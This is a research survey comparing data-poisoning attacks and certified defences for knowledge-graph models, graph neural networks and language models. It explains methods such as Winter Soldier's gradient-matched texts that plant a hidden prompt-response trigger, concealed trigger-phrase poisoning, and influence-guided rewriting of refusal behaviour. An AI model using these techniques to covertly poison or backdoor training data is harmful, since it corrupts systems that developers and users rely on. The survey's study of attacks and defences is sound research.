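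Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Margins*, asked which kinds of facts matter most to a model. They define a fact's separation margin as its score minus the score that only the top 1% of wrong answers to the same question exceed:

$$\text{Sep}(s,r,o)=\psi(s,r,o)-Q_{0.99}\{\psi(s,r,e): (s,r,e)\notin G\}$$

They sorted the training facts by margin and deleted facts from the bottom, the top or one of three bands in between. To add facts, they kept a subject and relation from the graph and picked a new object from a particular part of the margin distribution. They ran 5,082 experiments, covering seven graphs, six models, budgets from 2% to 10% and random edits for comparison.

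Deletions usually did the most damage in the middle margin bands. Memariani and colleagues suggest that the model has hardly learned the facts with the lowest margins, while other facts support those with the highest. This pattern may explain why a model's confidence in a fact had almost no rank correlation with the fact's influence in the 2019 retraining test. If influence rises and then falls as confidence grows, the rank correlation can be near zero even though confidence helps predict influence.

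Additions usually did the most damage when their margins were low, which fits the factor $1-p$ in the CRIAGE estimate. Additions with high margins often improved the victim model. Enlarging WN18RR by 2% with such additions raised the MRR of ComplEx by as much as 15.1%, probably because some of the added facts were true but missing from the graph.

The table gives the largest relative drop in DistMult's MRR at a budget of 10%. In the ensemble columns, the attacker has no access to the victim's scores and averages the rankings of several substitute models.

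| Graph | Deleting, victim's scores | Deleting, ensemble | Adding, victim's scores | Adding, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 17.9% | 30.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| FB15k-237 | 17.1% | 22.4% | 6.3% | 9.8% |

Each figure is the largest of six noisy results, one for each way of choosing facts, so it exaggerates the effect. The noise is large enough that, with the victim's scores, deleting 2% of WN18RR lowered DistMult's MRR by up to 13.4%, but deleting 4% lowered it by only 8.6%. The largest drop in the study, 60.9% for a model called Keci on FB15k-237, is identical with and without the victim's scores, although the two methods should select different facts. A random deletion that led to a failed training run would explain both the size of the drop and the match. Memariani and colleagues include neither CRIAGE nor the attribution attacks, so the results don't show whether margins are a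 better guide than either.

In *LLMAtKGE*, the language model chooses each edit by answering a multiple-choice question. For deletions, the options are the neighbouring facts whose text is most similar to the target's. For additions, the options are central entities within three steps of the target, and the chosen one replaces an entity in an influential fact. The targets are test facts that four models all rank first. This should greatly reduce the effect of retraining seen on FB15k-237, since a fact is unlikely to rank first in all four models by luck.

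Attacks on systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph are harder to compare with any of these. In *RAG Safety*, the attacker adds 20 false facts per question, four for each of five wrong answers, and the only baseline is random modification. None of the four newer attacks optimises a continuous vector. The strongest result for continuous search on knowledge graphs is still ROAR, a 2023 attack that optimises entity embeddings and then looks for matching facts. But ROAR also used a different loss from the attacks it beat.

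### What the comparisons mix together

The tests of CRIAGE differ in almost everything except the models.

| | Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Bhardwaj and colleagues, attribution | Bhardwaj and colleagues, patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | WN18, YAGO3-10 | WN18RR, FB15k-237 | WN18RR, FB15k-237 |
| Targets | All test facts, or 100 narrow firsts | 100 random firsts | All ranked tenth or better |
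| Edits per target | 1 | 1 | 2, or 4 for composition |
| Allowed edits | Facts with the same object | Facts with either entity | Facts with either entity |

The studies also differ in how many edits they make at once. If one false fact is added for each WN18 test fact and all are added together, the total is 5,000, or 3.5% of the training set. The attribution study added at most 100 to each graph. Edits meant for one target can harm another, so the larger number of edits may explain part of CRIAGE's success in 2019.

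Cosine similarity followed by replacement beats CRIAGE at adding facts to WN18RR, but even within the same study, the two attacks use different scores, candidate sets and ways of producing a valid fact. CRIAGE's poor result could come from its estimate, from a gradient search that stopped at an unhelpful vector, or from an inverter that returned the wrong pair. The estimate seems the most likely cause, because it also did badly in deletion, which used no gradient search.

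Zhang and colleagues' attack enumerates a sample of the possible additions. In the attribution study it matched CRIAGE almost exactly, at 0.98 on WN18RR. Both attacks barely beat random edits, so comparing them can't show which search is better either.

### An experiment that would isolate the search

A fair test would give both searches the same trained model, targets, candidate set and estimate. DistMult on WN18RR is a good choice because random edits have little effect there. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 1,109 test facts that DistMult ranked first, and the experimenter could keep those that stay first in several separate training runs. For each target, the candidates would be all facts with the same object, about 446,000 before removing those already in the graph.

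The experimenter would then choose one addition per target in each of these ways:

1. Take a random candidate.
2. Compute the CRIAGE estimate for every candidate and take the best.
3. Run the gradient search with a norm limit and decode the result with the inverter.
4. Run the same gradient search, but use the inverter only to make a shortlist, and take the candidate with the best estimate.

Much of the question could be answered before any retraining, by comparing estimates of damage. The difference between the estimates for the optimised vector and the best enumerated fact is the relaxation gap, provided that the gradient search has found the best vector within the norm limit. Restarting the search from several points would help check this. The difference between the estimates for the best enumerated fact and the fact that the inverter returns is the damage lost in producing a valid edit,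 and the shortlist would show how much of that loss a better use of the decoder could recover. At the rate assumed earlier, enumerating all the candidates takes less than half a second per target, or about seven minutes for 1,109 targets.

Retraining would then show whether edits with higher estimated damage actually do more damage. Enumeration's edits will score at least as high on the estimate as the decoded ones, but enumeration is also the search most likely to pick a fact whose effect the estimate exaggerates. If its edits did no more damage than the decoded ones after retraining, an attacker would gain more from a more accurate estimate than from a better search.

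The experimenter could limit interference between edits by dividing the targets into 11 groups of about 100 and retraining ten times for each group and method. Ten more runs on the unedited graph bring the total to 450 training runs. If the difference in reciprocal rank between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.3 across targets, about 800 targets are enough to detect a difference of 0.03 in MRR with 80% power.

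Nations is also small enough that retraining on every possible addition would find the true best edit. Each target has 784 possible additions, so retraining five times on each one for ten targets would take 39,200 runs, or a little over two days at five seconds per run. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' 2019 retraining test was about a twentieth of this size, and they did not compare its best addition with the one their gradient search would have returned.

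## What changes when the records are long texts?

A false fact about a known object has two open slots, a subject and a relation. A training text has one slot for every token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a passage of 256 tokens has about $10^{1201}$ possible forms, and no effect estimate is fast enough to score them all.

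Enumeration still works when the attacker changes only one token. There are 49,135 possible replacements at a given position, or about 12.6 million across the whole passage. That is only about three times the number of possible additions for a YAGO3-10 target, but scoring each replacement means computing a gradient for an entire network. For a model with 135 million parameters, this takes about $2\times10^{11}$ operations per passage. A GPU that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need under two minutes to score every replacement at one position, seven hours for every one-token replacement in the passage, and about 5,000 years for every pair of replacements. To change more than one token at a time, the attacker needs either a short list of candidates or a continuous search.

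### Teaching a secret that the data never contain

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) uses a continuous search to detect the unauthorised use of a dataset. The dataset's owner secretly chooses a prompt of random tokens and a random response, then adds texts to the dataset that teach a model to answer the prompt with the response. If someone else's model later gives that response to the prompt, it was almost certainly trained on the dataset.

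The search has to find texts that teach the model the secret without containing it. Adding the secret itself would be simplest, but a developer can stop a model from repeating passages of its training data, which would hide the evidence.

The search uses gradient matching. Let $g(s)$ be the gradient of the model's loss on the secret response, given the secret prompt, and let $g(x_i)$ be the gradient of the ordinary next-token loss on the added text $x_i$. The owner looks for $n$ texts that maximise

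$$\cos\Bigl(g(s),\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\Bigr)$$

When the cosine is 1, the two gradients point in the same direction, so a small training step on the added texts changes the parameters in the same direction as a step on the secret would. The 2025 preprint of *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, scored each text separately. The published version scores the sum of the texts' gradients, so each text can supply part of the gradient.

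Apart from the scaling, the cosine is an influence function without the Hessian. In the 2019 retraining test on knowledge graphs, that score ranked edits fairly well on Kinship and poorly on Nations, so a good match doesn't guarantee a large effect after training. The cosine does avoid one problem with the CRIAGE estimate, which can grow without limit.

### A distribution over tokens at every position

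To make the texts continuous, Bouaziz and colleagues give every position a score $\Psi_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The Gumbel-Softmax trick turns these scores into weights:

$$\pi_v=\frac{\exp\bigl((\Psi_v+\gamma_v)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_u\exp\bigl((\Psi_u+\gamma_u)/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here $\gamma_v$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, drawn afresh each time, and $\tau$ is a temperature. With this noise, the token with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the distribution defined by the scores. The formula replaces that draw with a smooth approximation so a gradient can pass through it.

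If three tokens have noisy scores of 1, 0.4 and −0.5, their weights are 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 at a temperature of 1, and 0.95, 0.05 and almost 0 at a temperature of 0.2. A low temperature keeps the weights close to a single real token but makes the gradients less stable. Because the final text will be a random draw, the noise is needed to make the search optimise the average result over many approximate draws, instead of the result for one blend that no real token resembles.

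The model normally looks up one embedding for each token, but here it receives the mixed embedding $\sum_v\pi_v e_v$, a weighted average of all the token embeddings. The owner computes the cosine for the mixed text and uses its gradient to adjust the scores. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest token embedding, so the vectors can't keep growing as they do in the free-vector search for a false fact.

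A 256-token passage has a score for each of 49,136 tokens at every position, or about 12.6 million scores, which fit in 50 megabytes. The number of possible single-token replacements is only 256 smaller, but the gradient adjusts all the scores at once. Bouaziz and colleagues take 200 steps with a batch of 64, for a total of 12,800 evaluations. That is about a quarter of the number needed to try every token at one position, although each evaluation takes longer because it differentiates a gradient.

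### From distributions back to text

After the optimisation, the owner draws one token at each position from the resulting distribution, converts the tokens to text and scatters the text through the dataset. The draws are independent, so small uncertainties add up. If the most probable token at every position has a probability of 0.99, a 256-token passage will contain two or three other tokens on average, and only 8% of passages will contain none. An owner could draw several passages and keep the one with the best cosine, as some of the graph attacks do with their samples.

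Text requires another conversion that graphs don't, between tokens and strings. A tokenizer splits text into tokens by fixed rules, but several token sequences can spell the same string. If the search picks the tokens "in" and "put", the resulting text is "input", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. Some tokens also stand for fragments of a character, and a random sequence of these may not decode to valid text.

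This matters for the secret prompt because the owner has to send that prompt to the suspect model as text. If the tokenizer split the text differently, the model would receive a different prompt from the one used in the search. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore decode the random prompt, re-encode the text and use the new tokens as the secret prompt. One round trip is enough if decoding the new tokens returns the same text.

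The added texts go through the same conversion when a developer tokenises the dataset, so the model may train on slightly different tokens from those the search chose. The experiments include any damage this causes, but they don't measure it separately.

### How well the hidden texts work

Bouaziz and colleagues optimised texts on one trained model, added them to a training set and trained a new model on that set, starting from different random parameters. The models had 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion parameters. The added texts usually made up 0.003% of the training tokens. In a set of 5 billion tokens, that is 150,000 tokens, or about 590 passages including repeats. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change significantly.

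To test a model, the owner checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $\ell$ most likely predictions. The owner drew the response at random, so each token has a probability of $\ell/49{,}136$ of being among them if the model never saw the dataset. The binomial distribution then gives a p-value, the probability that such a model would do at least as well.

The p-values were as low as $10^{-14}$ for the model with 360 million parameters, using four secrets with one-token responses. They are strong evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but they exaggerate differences between attacks. The table shows the results for a new model with 135 million parameters when the owner optimised the texts on models of different sizes. The last column is calculated from the binomial formula with $\ell=10$.

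| Owner's model | p-value | Secret responses among the top ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | $8.13\times10^{-4}$ | 1 of 4 |
| 360 million | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ | 2 of 4 |
| 1.4 billion | $3.37\times10^{-11}$ | 3 of 4 |

Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that texts made with larger models work better on smaller models. The p-values differ by a factor of more than ten million, but this difference comes from one extra correct token at each step.

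The size of the new model had a clearer effect. With five-token responses, the share of secret tokens among the top 20 predictions was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. The largest model trained on twice as many tokens as the others, so the same percentage of added text amounted to twice as much text. But the two smaller models trained on equal amounts, so model size probably matters. Further training on a billion clean tokens left all three figures unchanged.

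The texts also worked on a 360-million-parameter model with a different tokenizer. Bouaziz and colleagues decoded the secret response and re-encoded it with the new tokenizer, and 59% of its tokens were among the model's top 20 predictions. The p-value no longer applies because the re-encoded tokens aren't a uniform random draw from the new vocabulary.

The optimised texts were compared with two baselines that need no search. In the verbatim baseline, the owner adds the secret itself, and this taught the secret best. In the pairwise-token baseline, every text is random except for one token of the prompt and one of the response, which are in their proper places. Its p-values reached only about $10^{-4}$ in the test where the optimised texts reached $10^{-14}$. The optimised texts therefore do more than link individual prompt tokens to response tokens.

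Neither baseline shows whether the continuous relaxation was a good way to search, because both replace the gradient-matching objective as well as the search method. A fair comparison would keep the objective and computing time fixed and replace only the relaxation with a discrete search. It could start by comparing the cosines from the two searches before training a new model.

A model can also learn text that is absent from its training data without such optimisation. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers built fine-tuning texts by hand that shared no sequence of $n$ consecutive tokens with a chosen passage. After a few gradient steps, a model could complete the passage word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues argue that optimised texts work when they make up a far smaller share of the data than hand-built ones must. But the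 two results are hard to compare, because fine-tuning an existing model for a few steps is much easier than training a new one on billions of tokens.

### Replacing one token at a time

An older method searches only among real texts. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make a chosen phrase change a model's output, using training examples that don't contain the phrase. Sameer Singh, one of the three researchers behind CRIAGE, also worked on this attack.

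The search starts from a sentence that contains the phrase and replaces its tokens one by one. For each position, the attacker simulates one training step on the current sentence and computes the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the token's embedding. The dot product of this gradient with each embedding in the vocabulary gives a rough score for each replacement. The attacker then repeats the simulated step with each of the 50 best replacements and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

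The attacker therefore uses the gradient only to select candidate tokens, then ranks them by the loss. For a 256-token passage, checking 50 candidates at each position takes 12,800 evaluations instead of 12.6 million. The attacker measures the loss on a valid sentence, so decoding introduces no error. But the loss is measured after one simulated training step rather than a complete training run. To make the sentences work on unknown models, Wallace and colleagues average the gradient over several models and random batches.

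An attack on a sentiment classifier added 50 examples to a training set of about 67,000. For one phrase, the attack succeeded in 49% of test cases when the added examples did not contain the phrase and in 100% when they did. The verbatim baseline in *Winter Soldier* shows the same pattern. In both cases, the attacker needs a search only because the attacker must conceal what the added text is meant to teach the model.

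### Decoding during the search

Later researchers have mostly used gradient matching to produce useful training text. In *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a few synthetic examples whose gradient matches that of a large real dataset. Replacing the real dataset's gradient with a secret's gives nearly the same objective as in *Winter Soldier*.

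GradMM keeps two copies of each text, one made of free embeddings and one of real tokens, and updates them in turn. The first step improves the gradient match of the free copy while a penalty holds it near the token copy. The second converts the free copy into tokens to update the token copy. The third records the remaining gap between the copies and uses it to correct the next round. Decoding therefore influences the search in every round, not only at the end.

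Nguyen and colleagues also compared two decoders. One picks the token with the nearest embedding at each position, and the other does the same but chooses only from the 200 tokens that are most likely to follow the preceding text under the language model. They fine-tuned a model on each decoder's texts to classify film reviews.

| Decoder | Accuracy | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest token | 80.8% | 13.3 |
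| Nearest among 200 likely tokens | 90.0% | 5.2 |

Log-perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so lower values mean more natural text. The second decoder's texts can never be closer to the optimised embedding than the first's, yet they trained a much better model, possibly because a match at the starting parameters isn't enough and natural text keeps moving the model in a useful direction as the parameters change.

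GradMM also filters its texts after decoding. It generates 200, discards those that now belong to the wrong category, and keeps those with the best gradient match while balancing the categories. This left 68 texts and raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.0%.

The results also show when it is worth creating new records instead of choosing existing ones. The table compares GradMM's results on the film reviews with those of the best of three methods that select real examples.

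| Number of examples | GradMM | Best selection of real examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 76.6% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 82.2% |
| 20 | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 89.7% |

The advantage almost disappears at 20 examples. With so few records, each synthetic text has to provide the signal of many real ones, and perhaps no single real review can do that. But the selection methods don't score reviews by gradient match, so part of the difference may come from the objective.

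*Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A fast selection method first shrinks a batch of real examples, and gradient matching then compresses the remaining examples into a few synthetic texts. This took 30% less time than gradient matching alone, with similar accuracy.

Word order is a separate difficulty. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who see a gradient and try to reconstruct the private text that produced it, which is gradient matching with a known right answer. Continuous optimisation can recover many of the tokens but often puts them in the wrong order, because a token's embedding affects the gradient more than its position does. Feng and colleagues therefore alternate continuous optimisation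 with beam search, a discrete method that builds the sequence position by position and keeps several of the best partial orders. Their method recovered up to 92.9% of the private data. A search for poisoned text doesn't have to reproduce a particular original, but it could also get stuck with badly ordered tokens if their order affects what the model learns.

### Editing documents that already exist

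An attacker can also start from real documents, which splits the search into choosing the documents and changing their words. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) chooses the documents by enumeration, scoring the training documents with an influence function, and then uses gradients to change the words.

On images, where pixels can change by small amounts, the attack raised the probability of the wrong label in all 2,000 trials. It edited 100 of 45,000 training images and raised the share of test images that received the attacker's label from 10% to 37%. On a small language model trained on children's stories, the attacker optimised a distribution over tokens at each position and then took the most likely token. This changed about 10% of the tokens in each document. The edits shifted probabilities in the intended direction in most trials but changed the model's top prediction at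 only about 0.1% of the relevant positions.

Rosser and colleagues suggest that errors in the influence estimate and the discreteness of text both weaken the attack. Another of their experiments suggests that decoding the optimised changes into real tokens is only part of the problem. They trained a small transformer to encrypt short strings and avoided decoding by adding the changes directly to the token embeddings. They still struggled to overturn answers the model was confident about.

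In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the influence scores but drop the gradient-based edits. They choose 2.5% of a fine-tuning dataset by influence and replace the responses with ready-made ones that either decline to answer or answer when the model should decline. Across four models, this changed how often the model declined unanswerable questions more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

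Deleting the same influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, although influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of such changes. The scores therefore predicted the effect of reweighting poorly but were still useful for finding examples to rewrite. The rewritten responses openly demonstrate the behaviour and cover a much larger share of the data than the edits in *Infusion*, so the two studies don't show that plain rewriting is better for an attacker who has to stay hidden.

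### Training a generator to write the texts

In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) train a language model to generate the training texts, which avoids both the relaxation and the decoder. The generator writes a batch, a second model trains on it, and a meta-gradient through that training gives each text a score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring texts more likely. Every candidate is real text from the start, and the gradient affects only the generator's parameters.

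The generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a chosen pattern, such as a QR code, in the signs of the changes to the model's output weights. Its success depended on the quality of the score. The generator failed when Thrush and colleagues computed the meta-gradient through plain gradient descent, but succeeded when they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter.

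For a single step of plain gradient descent, the score is the dot product between the text's gradient and the target's. Gradient matching in *Winter Soldier* uses almost the same quantity, so it might also improve if it accounted for the victim's optimiser.

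## What do these searches tell someone defending a dataset?

A defender wants to know the most damage that any allowed set of edits could do. A successful attack gives a lower bound on that damage, so if retraining on the edited data lowers accuracy by ten points, the worst case is at least ten points. A defender learns very little from a failed attack, because a better search might have succeeded. In the 2018 tests on networks that classify whole graphs, for example, a gradient attack did almost no harm, but a genetic search cut accuracy by about a third.

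A failed search proves that the data are safe only if it covered every allowed edit and scored each one exactly. Using the CRIAGE estimate to score all 4.56 million additions for a YAGO3-10 target covers every allowed edit, but the scores are not exact because the estimate ignores changes in every embedding except the object's.

### Turning a relaxation into a guarantee

To get an upper bound, the defender can imagine an attacker with more freedom than the real one and work out the best this attacker could do. Let $S$ be the set of valid attacks, $R$ a larger set that contains all of them, $D$ the true damage and $U$ a score that never understates it. Then

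$$\max_{x\in S} D(x)\ \le\ \max_{x\in R} U(x)$$

The relaxation gap hurts an attacker, who can't use an invalid edit, but it only makes a defender's bound too pessimistic. That bound is guaranteed only if the defender finds the true maximum of the relaxed problem or a value above it, and a gradient search that stops at a local optimum may return a lower value.

The free-vector search for false facts can't supply such a bound, because its maximum is infinite and the CRIAGE estimate sometimes understates the damage. In the example with six additions, the estimate was −0.14 for an edit whose exact effect was −0.15.

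The condition on $U$ is easy to miss. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) studies changes to the node features of a trained network. It lets binary features take any real value, replaces the network's activation functions with linear ones, and solves the resulting problem with a formula. The paper states that the optimum of this simplified problem is an upper bound on the true worst case.

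Relaxing the features keeps the upper bound valid, but the straight lines can make it invalid in a two-layer network. For example, a network with one node and one feature $x$ might compute $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Changing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. With straight lines the output is $x-x$, which is always 0, so the supposed upper bound is 0.

### An exact certificate for flipped labels

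A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives one for attackers who change the labels of training nodes.

The main obstacle is that the attacker's problem contains a whole training run. Sabanayagam and colleagues get around it by considering infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, training such a network gives the same predictions as training a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler model. For two classes, with labels $y_i=\pm1$ on $m$ training nodes, the prediction for node $t$ is the sign of

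$$p_t=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

Here $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the output for node $t$, and doesn't depend on the labels. Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a constant $C$. The certificate then takes four steps:

1. Let the attacker choose new labels $\tilde y_i$, with at most $B$ changes, to push $p_t$ as far as possible towards the other class.
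2. Replace the training run with the equations that optimal weights must satisfy. SVM training is a convex problem, so any weights that satisfy them are a global optimum.
3. Replace each product $z_i=\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ with linear inequalities.
4. Give the result to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are problems with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers.

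The third step is exact because $\tilde y_i$ can only be 1 or −1. The inequalities are

$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i)$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, then $z_i$ can only be $\alpha_i$, and if $\tilde y_i=-1$, it can only be $-\alpha_i$. Similar methods work for the remaining products. If the worst $p_t$ still has its original sign, no set of $B$ flips can change the prediction.

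Solvers of this kind usually combine relaxation with enumeration. They first let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. This relaxed problem is easy to solve exactly, and its solution bounds what the attacker can achieve. If the bound doesn't settle the question, the solver fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, bounds each half, and drops any half that can't contain a better attack than the best one found so far. In the worst case, it still has to examine an exponential number of cases.

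In one test, Sabanayagam and colleagues used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. The table shows the share of a standard graph convolutional network's predictions that are guaranteed to stay the same, whichever labels the attacker flips.

| Labels flipped, at most | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions guaranteed | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 8.4% |

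These figures assume that the attacker chooses one set of flips for all 50 test nodes. If the attacker can choose the worst set for each node separately, four flips are enough to leave no guaranteed predictions. A defender who worries about one particular prediction needs this stricter test.

Exhaustive enumeration is feasible for this graph, although Sabanayagam and colleagues call it infeasible beyond one or two flips. With two classes, the 20 labels have only about a million combinations. If training an SVM on 20 records takes a millisecond, trying them all takes 17 minutes and covers every budget. The solver took 4.2 hours on average, and in rare cases up to three days, to compute the certificate that covers all the test nodes at once. Enumeration quickly becomes infeasible on larger problems. On Citeseer, with six classes and 120 labelled nodes, there are about $6\times10^{13}$ ways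 to change six labels, and trying them all at the same speed would take about 1,800 years.

For more than two classes, Sabanayagam and colleagues also offer a relaxed certificate. The model has one SVM per class. A changed label should affect all of them consistently, but the relaxation lets the attacker choose different changes for each. A prediction is safe if the lowest score the attacker can give the predicted class exceeds the highest it can give any other class. On Citeseer, the relaxed and exact certificates gave identical results for three of four networks. For the fourth, the share of nodes guaranteed to be classified correctly after one label flip was 34.7% with the relaxed certificate and 35.3% with the exact one. On the full Cora-ML graph, the exact certificate took too long to compute, while the relaxed one averaged 20 minutes per node.

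The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The difference between a finite network and an infinitely wide one shrinks as the finite network gets wider, but the theory doesn't give the size of that difference for a particular network. The guarantee also covers only changes to labels.

When the attacker changes node features instead, $Q$ changes too. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) get an upper bound on the damage by letting every entry of $Q$ vary separately between its lowest and highest possible values, including combinations that no real features produce. They also ran a gradient attack through the training process to get a lower bound. The two bounds were close for small feature changes but diverged for larger ones, and the true worst case could lie anywhere between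 them.

### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) guarantees a limit on the effect of edits without analysing the training process. A hash function, which computes a number from a record's content, assigns each record to one of $k$ partitions. The defender trains a separate classifier on each partition and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting one record affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Replacing a record counts as two edits, because the old and new versions may belong to different partitions.

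If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and its strongest rival has $n_2$, the prediction survives any

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

edits, where $\tau$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For example, if 60 classifiers vote 40 to 15 to 5, the prediction survives any 12 edits. The proof gives the attacker the power to turn any classifier with a single edit, which is more than a real attacker can usually do.

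The guarantee doesn't depend on the content of the added records, so it holds whether the attacker chooses from 4.56 million false facts or $10^{1201}$ possible passages of text. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it covered at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The defender has to train $k$ models, each on a fraction of the data. This split would probably work badly for a knowledge graph. In WN18 an average object has 3.5 facts, so most of 60 partitions would contain no facts about it.

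*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that one changed label is enough to flip a classifier's vote with computed bounds on how many changes each partition needs. Suppose five classifiers vote four to one. Changing the result requires flipping two votes, so the original formula guarantees it against one changed label. But if the two easiest classifiers to flip need six and nine changes, the result is guaranteed against any 14.

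Finding the smallest attack that changes the winner is another integer program. Mohgaonkar and colleagues relax it by requiring the new class to overtake only the original winner, not every other class. They prove that the relaxed problem has the same optimum, because if a third class ends up ahead, the attacker could have promoted that class instead with an attack no larger. The relaxed problem is a form of the knapsack problem and can be solved in polynomial time.

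On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the median guarantee for correctly classified images was 219 changed labels with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Using more partitions weakened the guarantee in this setting, where the individual classifiers were already robust. These results assume infinitely wide networks.

For graphs, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced PGNNCert, a partition-and-vote certificate that covers changes to nodes, edges and features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared it with an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges, so changes to them cannot affect it. The ordinary network did better on every dataset. Memory limits restricted PGNNCert to 60 partitions in this test, so the results may understate its best performance. Even so, a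 defender has no reason to use the graph if the certified model that uses it does worse than one that ignores it.

### Using CRIAGE to find errors

Defenders can also use an effect estimate to clean data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues picked 100 true facts, added a random false fact about each one's object, and retrained DistMult. To find each false fact, they searched all the facts about the same object and chose the one whose removal had the smallest estimated effect on the true fact's score. They reasoned that the model should rely least on an error because it fits badly with the facts around it.

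The table shows how often the false fact ranked first or in the top two. In the first two columns, the false fact had a random subject and relation, and in the last two it kept the true fact's relation.

| Method | Random relation, first | Random relation, top two | Same relation, first | Same relation, top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.7% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Lowest model score | 16% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
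| CRIAGE | 42% | 62% | 55% | 76% |

CRIAGE did much better than either alternative, but it was given the information that every neighbourhood contained exactly one error. In a real graph, most neighbourhoods may contain none. If 1% of facts are false and each neighbourhood has five facts, about 5% of neighbourhoods contain an error. If the defender then removes one fact from each neighbourhood and finds 55% of the errors, about 97 of every 100 removed facts will be true.

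The planted errors were also random, while an attacker picks false facts that have a large effect. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe their rule both as choosing the smallest change and as choosing the lowest value of $\Delta$, the score before removal minus the score after it. If an attacker adds a fact that suppresses the target, removing it raises the target's score, so $\Delta$ is negative. Sorting by signed value, lowest first, puts such a fact near the top of the defender's list, while sorting by size, smallest first, puts it near the bottom.

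### The cost of defending against ROAR

Xi and colleagues tested two defences against ROAR, their attack on systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. One defence removes the facts that fit the learned embeddings worst. The table shows how removing them affected the share of ordinary questions for which the system ranked the correct answer in its top five.

| Facts removed | Software vulnerability | Diagnosis | Freebase |
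|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Raising the share of removed facts from 10% to 30% lowered the attack's success on vulnerability questions by 0.23 but also lowered accuracy on ordinary vulnerability questions by 0.21. The filter may work poorly because it measures fit with the same formula ROAR uses to choose its false facts, so the attacker has already selected facts that should score well.

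The other defence trains the system on questions with misleading evidence added, paired with the correct answers. It weakened attacks that combined false facts with altered questions to promote a chosen answer, especially when training used more misleading evidence than the attacker did. It was much less effective when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. It offers no protection against an attacker who only adds false facts, because that attacker leaves the questions unchanged.

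### Recent tests of graph defences

Many published defences look stronger than they are because they were tested against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. *GPromptShield* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Mujkanovic and colleagues, who sorted 49 defences into categories and found that researchers had tested almost all of them only against attacks designed for other models. Mujkanovic's group built new attacks against a representative of each category. The resulting collection of about 2,700 altered graphs is now a minimum test for other defences.

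A low error rate under standard attacks is hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), the average misclassification rate of GNNGuard, a network that gives less weight to suspicious edges, rose from 5.5% with a budget of one edit to 17.6% with five. These rates could mean that GNNGuard is robust or that the attacks were poorly suited to it. There is reason to doubt the attacks, because simple baselines in the same benchmark rivalled published methods against some defences.

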